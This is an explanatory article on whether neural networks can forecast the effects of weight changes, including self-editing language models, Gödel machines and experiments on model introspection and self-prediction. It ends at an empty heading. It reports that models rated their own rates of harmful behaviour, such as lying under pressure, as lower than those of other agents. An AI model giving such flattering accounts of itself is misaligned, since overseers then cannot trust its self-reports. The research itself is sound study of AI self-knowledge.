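# Can neural networks predict the effects of changes to their own weights?

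## What it would mean to predict the effect of a weight change

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training sets. Changing the weights afterwards, by training further or writing in new values, changes how the network behaves, but for a large language model the new values give hardly any hint of how. The usual practice is to make the change, run the new network and measure the result. In November 2026, research groups let language models write new weights into other networks and, in cases such as *Self-WSP* by Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), into themselves. This made it a practical question whether anyone could predict the result beforehand, and whether the network itself might be well placed to do so. A system that can predict the effects of such changes could improve itself on purpose. Otherwise, it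 has to try changes and keep the ones that score well, and the people overseeing it learn what a change did only after it has been made.

### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a vector, the hidden state, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

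h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever the weights of layer ℓ compute. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately and which, by the count in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), holds about two thirds of the weights. The final hidden state, from which the model derives its probabilities, is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. A weight change in one layer therefore enters at a known place, as a different addition to the sum. Every later layer then reads the altered sum and computes something different in turn, which is where the trouble starts. Some behaviours, refusing a request for instance, go with a shift of the hidden state along one particular unit vector, and researchers call such a vector a direction.

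Training lowers a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over many tokens of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, −log p is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, −log p is 0.11. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

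Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an already trained model with a smaller set of examples. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged during fine-tuning and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can later remove. One common adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 new numbers and leaves the 16.8 million old ones fixed. In an edit, a person or a program works out new values and writes them in without any training.

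### The question, stated exactly

Let w be the full list of a network's weights before the change, and let d be the new weights minus the old, so the changed network has weights w + d. Let B(w) be any behaviour of interest, such as the share of maths problems the network solves or how often it refuses. A forecast is a statement about B(w + d) that someone makes from w, d and whatever else they know, without running the changed network. They may run the unchanged network as often as they like, but running the changed one, even on ten questions, counts as measurement.

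Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture fully specify what it does on every possible input. The effect of a weight change is therefore in some sense determined before anyone runs the changed network. A forecaster needs a way to find that effect with less compute, more safely, or earlier than by running the network.

Predicting the effect of a weight change can mean predicting the sign of the effect (whether the target behaviour improves), its size, the side effects, or the mechanism (why the change has these effects). A forecaster can easily be good at one of these and useless at another.

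A record of correctly predicting the sign of an effect means little unless one knows the base rate. Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits, one at a time, to a small language model and scored each edited model on 128 school maths questions. Only 24 edits raised the score by more than the measurement noise, so a forecaster who answered "no improvement" every time would have been right in 93% of cases without knowing anything about the edits.

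Side effects are hard to predict for a different reason. The list of behaviours that a weight change could affect is endless, and however good the method, a forecaster can compute an expected change only for those somebody thought to write down.

Any fluent system can give a reason for its prediction, so the reason should be tested on changes no one has tried yet, such as an edit half as large or the same edit one layer higher. Ling and colleagues report an edit that raised their model's score on a maths benchmark about fivefold. The model correctly predicted that the score would rise, but it explained that the edit would undo a mistaken scaling of some weights by a certain number. The edit actually multiplied those weights by that number.

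### How far calculation goes

Calculus offers a forecast for any change small enough. If L is the loss, g the gradient and H the Hessian (the table recording how each weight's slope shifts as every other weight moves, in other words the curvature), then

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The term g·d multiplies each weight's slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. Keeping only the terms through g·d gives a first-order forecast, and the last term corrects for curvature.

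A toy network with two weights shows how this succeeds and fails. Its output is w₁w₂, the desired output is 1, and the loss is L = (w₁w₂ − 1)². At w = (1, 0.5), the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient is (−0.5, −1), and the Hessian has 0.5 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The change to predict is an equal increase in both weights.

| Change d | First-order forecast | Forecast with curvature | True change in loss |
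|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02) | −0.030 | −0.0295 | −0.0295 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.224 |
| (1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.25 | +3.75 |

The calculation is accurate for the smallest step. For the middle one, it gets the sign right but overstates the size of the change. For the largest, it predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.25 and cannot go below zero. The loss actually rises by 3.75, because the output moves from 0.5 past its target to 3. Including curvature still gives the wrong sign, with a predicted fall of 0.25. Raising both weights by t changes the loss by exactly −1.5t + 1.25t² + 3t³ + t⁴, and the second-order expansion leaves out the last two terms, which add up to about 0.00002 at t = 0.02 and 4 at t = 1.

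So calculation suffices for small changes and fails for large ones, but what counts as small in a real network has to be found by experiment. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) looked for weights they could delete from a digit-reading network. Deleting each of its 2,578 weights in turn and re-testing would have taken far too long at the time, so they calculated the effects instead. They assumed that training had finished, so that the gradient was zero, and that the weights did not interact. Under these assumptions, the predicted increase in error from deleting weight k is half its own curvature times its value squared. The predictions matched the measurements until they had deleted about 800 weights, some 30% of the network, and then failed, partly because the ignored interactions had grown too large. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network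 pruning*, included the interactions by using the whole Hessian, and reported that the simpler method often removes the wrong weights. The whole Hessian is too large to use today, since for a model with seven billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers can still compute Hd, the Hessian's effect along one chosen change, without building the whole Hessian.

The first-order forecast has been surprisingly accurate in recent measurements on language models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, added random changes to the adapter weights of nine models, from 82 million to 7 billion weights, and compared the true change in loss with g·d. The typical correlation for each model was between 0.70 and 1.00. When they made the changes ten times larger, the correlation fell for all nine models, in one 7-billion-weight model from 0.99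 to 0.46. For single steps of ordinary training after the early phase, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a correlation close to 1.0 between the forecast and actual change in the loss on individual tokens. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps fine-tuning close enough to the original weights for a linear model to approximate the outcome.

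Local expansions of the loss are less reliable over long stretches of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 150 million weights and, at every tenth of the run, tried training on a local expansion instead of the true loss. Starting one tenth of the way through, the expansion matched the true fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. Starting nine tenths of the way through, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, where 10% was the longest stretch they tested. Their expansion also left out the part of the curvature that can be negative. This omission matters because Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, included negative curvature and found that the full second-order forecast diverges at any step size, while the real training run stays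 stable.

All of this concerns loss, which is a poor proxy for behaviour. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested three of their models on five tasks, moving the weights a fixed distance along each task's gradient. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in 13 of the 15 cases. In one case, a model with 410 million weights answering yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy rose by ten percentage points. A step ten times longer gave that model 73% accuracy in one direction and 27% in the other. The loss curve gave little indication that this case would differ from the rest.

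### Four routes to a forecast

One way to predict the effect of a weight change is to calculate it from gradients. This requires the weights, some example data and a formula for the quantity of interest, but no understanding of the network.

Another approach is to treat the weights as data. Atkinson describes training a second network, a meta-model, to predict some property of a first network from its weights, such as its test performance. A meta-model could in principle take w + d as input just as easily as w, but it would need to have been trained on enough similar networks.

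Introspection is the one method of prediction available only to the network itself. The network reports on its own internal states or processes, using information about itself that others lack. This method is also the hardest to establish, because a correct self-report can also be produced without introspection. For example, a language model with a programming tool can compute a gradient of its own loss and use it to make an accurate prediction, but this shows only that it can do the calculation.

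The last route is to generalise from past experiments. Someone who has seen a hundred fine-tuning runs can use them to predict the next one, and a model might be able to do the same with runs it has read about. This route also includes trying a change on a small network to guess its effect on a large one.

Real systems mix these approaches. The largest model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) measured a direction in its own hidden states, proposed an edit along it, and reconsidered when a test showed that the edit did harm. This involved measurement and inference from earlier results, but didn't obviously require introspection.

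### Three comparisons

A good outcome after a weight change does not show that anybody foresaw it. Three comparisons help to tell.

The simplest test compares the chosen changes with the same number of random changes of the same kind, kept or discarded by the same rule. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights at random, the results were too bad to fit on the same chart, which is strong evidence that their calculation carried real information. When Ling and colleagues replaced their self-editing model with a random sampler, the sampler did worse on one maths benchmark but equally well on an easier one, where random changes and selection were therefore enough to match the model.

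Comparing the network with an equally informed outsider helps test for introspection. The outsider, which can be another model or a person, gets the same information and forecasts the same effect. If the outsider does as well, the network had no privileged access to itself. How strict this test is depends on what "equally informed" includes. It is fairly lenient if the outsider has the network's past answers. If the outsider has the full weights and unlimited computing time, the network's only possible advantage is reaching the answer with less computation, because the weights determine its behaviour.

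Someone who tries many changes and keeps the one that scores best has partly selected for luck, so the changed network must be tested on held-out problems, which played no part in finding or choosing the change. In one of Ling and colleagues' set-ups, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit for doing better on practice questions lowered accuracy on questions the editor had never been given. Language models also answer with some randomness. Asking the unchanged model the same 128 questions with a new random seed changed its score by a few points. A paired test reduces that problem by running the changed and unchanged models on the same problems with the same seeds. It is more convincing if the experimenters fix the test in advance, as *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* did with 490 further problems and eight answers to each.

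Formulas that forecast the effects of updates need to be tested on held-out data, just as edits do. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's formula for how much the result of two successive updates depends on their order matched the measured dependence almost perfectly (a median ratio of 1.002) when they computed both from the same data. When they estimated the effect on one sample and tested it on another, the forecast failed. They also used the same 32 examples to compute both the gradient and the score behind their correlations of 0.70 to 1.00, so those correlations may not hold on new data.

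### Rewriting oneself, with and without proof

Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) described a small network that could read and change its own weights. Every connection had an address. The network could output an address, and a special input then returned the weight stored there. Through other outputs, it could specify an address and an amount, and the weight there changed by that amount. Further inputs reported the network's errors. The connections that did the addressing had addresses too, so the network could also change how it modified itself.

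Schmidhuber called this a thought experiment and acknowledged that it required heavy computation at every step and had many local minima in which training could get stuck. The network has complete access to its weights, but nothing in the design predicts what a change will do before it takes effect. Instead, ordinary gradient descent selects starting weights whose later self-changes happen to turn out well. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) revived the idea in a more scalable form and noted that there had been few if any practical studies in between.

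The Gödel machine is at the opposite extreme, because it changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that interacts with the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms cover the hardware, the program's own code, what it may assume about the environment, and a utility function, typically expected future reward. The searcher generates pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it proves that switching to the rewrite now yields more utility than carrying on as before. The program then rewrites itself, including the proof searcher if necessary. Carrying on as before would include finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber points out that the proof establishes the sign of the difference between the two utilities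 without having to compute either one.

The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees they sometimes will be, or because it runs out of time. Neural networks face a more ordinary obstacle. The arithmetic of w + d is completely known, but whether w + d is more useful than w depends on the texts and tasks the network will meet, and nobody has axioms for those. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. An extra testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse an AI programming assistant that works with another, and no proof can settle beforehand whether adding the tool will help, even though the benefit may seem obvious. Schmidhuber did let his machine use what it observed about its own state as established fact in its proofs, and he remarked that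 running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

Zhang and colleagues dropped proof altogether. Their system rewrites the code around a language model whose own weights stay frozen, scores each new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of the versions that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which traces this line of work, no feasible version of the Gödel machine existed until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the versions since then test changes instead of proving that they help. A test covers only what the benchmark covers, and someone has to build and run the changed version first. Each round begins with a rough forecast, because the system studies a log of its results and proposes a feature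 that should help. But the system improves as long as some proposals score well, whether or not they rest on any understanding.

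## Whether language models know their own behaviour better than outsiders do

A network could predict the effect of a weight change by introspection only if it had privileged access to itself. Researchers have mostly looked for such access in an easier setting, where the weights stay fixed and the model predicts its own answers or reports on its hidden states. A model that fails at this is unlikely to predict the effects of weight changes by introspection.

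### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the test that most later work follows. They gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about the summits of a mountain, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its answer would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Asking about a property of the answer stops the model from passing the test by answering the prompt again. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

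They fine-tuned model A on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own answers, and model B on the same number of questions about A's answers. Then they tested both on sets of prompts left out of this training. If everything useful were in the examples, B should have done as well as A.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers better than the other model did. Llama, an open model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time, although it was the stronger model overall. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6%. Training on more examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting its own answers.

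The predicted probabilities provide further evidence. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not how often it would answer differently. Yet on one task, the trained Llama also predicted the frequencies of its less likely answers fairly well. The mean deviation between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training the outsider reduced it only to 21.3.

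The ability needed training and was narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they could not beat that guess when predicting the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out the answer as usual and later layers extracting the property the question asks about. This would explain the failures, because a model cannot work out a whole story in the computation for a single token.

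Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5%.

In a follow-up experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour that the model had to predict. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The results varied a lot by property. For the ethical stance of the answer, where random guessing would score 50%, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%, but for its third character they were only 24.9% and 18.3%.

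So GPT-4o's self-predictions changed along with its weights, without any retraining to predict the new behaviour. But GPT-4o already had its new weights when it made these predictions, and it used them to answer. If the model simulates itself, its predictions should change with its behaviour more or less automatically, because the same weights produce both. The experiment gives no reason to think that GPT-4o could have described its new behaviour before the fine-tuning.

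### How similar the outsider should be

A model could be the best predictor of its own answers simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore accounted for the similarity between models. It tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

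One study used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability and, separately, which one the model said was better English. It then compared each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. The stated preferences matched the model's own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict, and they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well. All the correlations were weak, at most 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose the next word in Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result.

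This is consistent with the result from *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues tested models that were not trained in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. The objection about similarity still stands, though. Swapping the roles of Llama and GPT-4o shows that neither won just by being the better predictor, but each could still have won only because it resembles itself more than the other model does. Training a model very similar to Llama on Llama's answers would be a fairer test.

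A quite different outsider can predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can, even though similarity favours the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviours and trace their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

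In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three families of open models on a wider range of questions about themselves. Their scores improved, but the models gained no consistent advantage over outsiders. Strong models can also mispredict their own behaviour in very simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short false statement to a school maths problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

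Other evidence suggests that models do have an advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much explanations of a model's behaviour help a separate predictor model predict that behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from models reading their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which does not produce any. However, the outside explainers all came from different families than the model they explained, so a more similar outside model might have done just as well.

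### Tendencies across many situations

Most of the behaviours that matter in a weight change are measured as rates, such as how often a model refuses a request, and a model cannot work out a rate by simulating one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know their own rates. They ran twelve models on nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. For each evaluation, they correlated various predictions with how the rate varied across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked this variation perfectly, and 0 would mean they were useless.

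| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
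| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Predictions were no worse when the question left out the model itself. The models did differ from one another, and on some evaluations nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. Models also showed no advantage when given more information about their past behaviour. When a model saw its own record on other situations, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record as an outside analyst.

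The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement. After subtracting what other models' behaviour predicted, Blandfort and Pawar found a small remaining correlation of 0.12 for self-predictions based on the exact questions. They caution that reading the questions well could produce this correlation without self-knowledge.

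### Training a model to predict itself moves the target

The obvious remedy is to train models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changes that behaviour. Let P(w) be what a model with weights w predicts about its own behaviour B(w). Training on a record of B(w) changes the weights by d and pulls the prediction P(w + d) towards B(w). The model making the prediction now behaves as B(w + d), however. Even if the training works perfectly, the prediction is off by

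B(w + d) − B(w)

which is the effect of the weight change. To get the prediction right in one round, the trainer would need to know that effect beforehand. Otherwise the trainer has to measure the new behaviour, train again and hope that it moves less each time.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how readily they say yes, then tested them on 40 categories of question excluded from the training data. All figures except those in the last column are correlations.

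| Model | Before training, prediction vs own behaviour | After training, prediction vs new behaviour | After training, prediction vs old behaviour | Shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted their current behaviour better after training than before. But Qwen's predictions still matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar see the same problem in Llama, whose behaviour shifted most. By these figures, however, Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better, as GPT-4o's did in the follow-up experiment of *Looking Inward*. Self-predictions therefore do not always become outdated when behaviour shifts, but finding out whether they have requires measuring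 the behaviour again. Zeng and colleagues mostly used answers recorded before training, on the assumption that small updates preserve most of a model's behaviour.

Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on a test of discrimination rose by 0.22. The correlation for a predictor that averaged the behaviour of other models rose by 0.13 on the same test, so more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from Llama becoming more typical.

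The gains in predicting single answers did not extend to general tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on Llama 3.3 70B, the model's accuracy in predicting properties of its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reported and actual tendencies only went from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Detecting a change to the hidden states

In the tests so far, the outsider can learn about the model by watching its answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models about something that does not show in any text they are given. The method, concept injection, begins by finding a vector for a concept. To get a vector that roughly represents dust, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about dust", recorded the hidden state at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden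 state for similar requests about other words.

Next, Lindsey told the model that researchers might have injected a thought into its network and asked whether it noticed one. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, Lindsey added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden states at one layer. In control trials, Lindsey added nothing. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought, and identified the concept correctly. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

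Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Some variants trained to refuse less gave many, and models without the later stages of training did no better than chance overall.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean was calm. If the vector was too weak, the model usually didn't detect it, and if it was too strong, the reply became incoherent. Detection also depended on the model being told about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

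An outsider who sees only the question cannot tell whether there was an injection, so these successes pass the outsider comparison unless the injection simply makes the model say yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

Small models fail that check. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the vectors pushed the model towards answering "yes". The effect was the same whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the effects on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

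### What the models detect

Even a model that passes this check may be noticing only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every injected trial in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without injecting anything into its hidden states. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Opus 4.1 because outsiders cannot alter its hidden states.

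Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own hidden states. Researchers sort a model's hidden states into groups, show the model some texts labelled by group, and ask it to label new ones. Llama 3.1 does well at this, but a simple classifier given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well or better. The groups followed properties of the text, so it was possible to guess them without access to the hidden states. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated to the meaning of the texts, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common group.

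In a second revisited experiment, models were asked whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt was having more influence inside them, with three possible answers. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% on one version, which was worse than an outside classifier that scored 57% after seeing only two words from each example, such as "France" and "Rome".

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that models' answers did not reflect changes made to their own processing, although a signal of the changes was present inside the models. Ferrara altered the hidden states or single components of eight open models as they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs, nothing was altered. Ferrara measured the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, which would be 0.5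 for guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, it was 0.5007.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, told altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and it classified all 200 test runs correctly, including those with changes along directions absent from its training. The test can therefore detect the ability where it exists. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, some of the signal did reach the output. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident after an alteration, and its confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

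Hahami and colleagues got better results from small models by asking a question whose answer could not be affected by a bias towards "yes". They injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model which one. With the best injection layer and strength, Llama 8B picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time. This may be compatible with Ferrara's finding, because a model that always gives the same yes-or-no answer may still be able to pick the odd one out. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights, so Ferrara's finding may not hold for much larger ones.

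They then trained models on this task. Averaged over all layers and injection strengths, a Llama with one billion weights improved from 9.6% to 60.6% at finding the right sentence out of ten, where guessing gives 10%. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is about the 50% that guessing gives.

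### Whether a report has the right cause

A correct report can still be unrelated to the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause of a model's choices and its reports about them. They invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and the price of a washing machine. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-32B on these characters' choices between pairs of products, without stating the preferences. Then they asked the model how much weight each character gives to each of five attributes.

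The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example asked for a report. Removing the adapter's layers in sequence showed that the information about preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier. In the smaller Qwen3-14B, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers produced much better reports than training all of them. This may be because the layers that put information into words can use the preferences only if an earlier layer has supplied them.

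Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair were trained on the same new character, but only one gave accurate reports. For each adapter, they calculated which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This is decent evidence that accurate reporting uses some of the same parts of the adapter as choosing does. It isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outsider who sees the choices can also work out the preferences, as the researchers did with a standard statistical method.

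### From answers to weights

Among these results, the strongest evidence that models know their own behaviour better than outsiders do is their advantage in predicting their short answers and their detection of injected concepts. However, similarity may explain part of the advantage in prediction, and models that detect injected concepts may only be noticing that something is odd. Even if both abilities are real, neither gives a model knowledge of its weights.

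The toy network from the previous section outputs w₁w₂, so the weights (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (2, 0.25) all give an output of 0.5. Raising w₁ by 0.2 changes the outputs to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.55. So even a network that could predict its own output perfectly couldn't predict the effect of this change without information about which pair of weights it had.

Language models have no obvious way of finding out their own weights. Their layers pass on hidden states, which are computed using the weights but do not contain them. Unlike Schmidhuber's 1993 network, a language model has no input for looking up its own weights. It can read them from a file with a programming tool, but an outsider can do the same.

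Concept injection comes closest to a weight change, because adding the same vector to the hidden state of every token is equivalent to editing one layer's constant term. Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes name the concept, but Lindsey did not ask it which layer had changed. Ferrara asked models where the alteration was and what kind of thing had changed, and found no more sign of introspection in their answers than in their yes-or-no answers. The Qwen model that described its characters' preferences gave five numbers for each, and the researchers had to remove parts of the adapter to find where in the network those numbers came from.

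Self-simulation is also limited as a way to predict the effects of weight changes. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models can learn to predict single answers because the computation for one prompt already contains the answer, whereas no single computation contains a tendency across thousands of prompts. The effects of weight changes are usually tendencies of this kind. A model also simulates itself using its current weights, so to forecast the effect of a proposed change this way, it would have to compute what a network with different weights would do.

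## Describing a weight change after it has been made

One way to forecast the effects of a weight change is to train a second network that takes the weights as input. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) lists what researchers have recovered from weights alone since 2020: a network's test accuracy, the optimiser and batch size used to train it, the task it was fine-tuned on and, in one case, some of its training examples.

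The predictions so far are coarse. If we know that a change will lower a model's accuracy by two points, we still don't know which questions it will start getting wrong.

### Many weights, one function

Reading weights is harder than it looks, because very different lists of weights can compute the same function. Take a network with one input, two neurons and the output

f(x) = v₁r(u₁x) + v₂r(u₂x)

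where r is some fixed function. The weights (u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂) = (3, −1, 2, 5) and (−1, 3, 5, 2) give the same output for every x, since the second list only swaps the two neurons. A reader that treats the weights as a plain list of numbers has to learn that all such orderings are equivalent, and a layer of just ten neurons has 3,628,800 of them. Researchers therefore design readers that respect this symmetry, for example by treating the network as a graph. LoRA adapters bring a further ambiguity. Doubling every number in one of the two thin matrices and halving every number in the other leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged.

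The order of neurons matters much less when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only a little, so each neuron keeps its position and each number in the weight difference corresponds to one weight in the original. Recent work on language models relies on this correspondence. Researchers load the change into the model and ask the model what has changed, instead of building a separate kind of network to read the change.

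### Naming a behaviour that no example names

Some models can describe a change without help. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as making risky economic decisions or getting the user to say a certain word. Although none of the examples included a description of the behaviour, the models could describe it afterwards, both in multiple-choice questions and in their own words. Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness.

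Some of a model's success at describing a change to its weights may come from the changed behaviour affecting its answer. A model that has learned to pick the risky option may also pick the riskier-sounding description of itself, even if nothing inside it represents the general tendency.

The ability is also unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained behaviours into Qwen3 models of three sizes, then asked the models about those behaviours. The models named the behaviour less than 10% of the time. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of two small models, each copy on 100 stories about a single news event. They then asked each copy, "What news headline have you been trained on?" For all 100 test copies of both models, a guess based on the reply got the lowest possible score.

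### Training an adapter to describe the change

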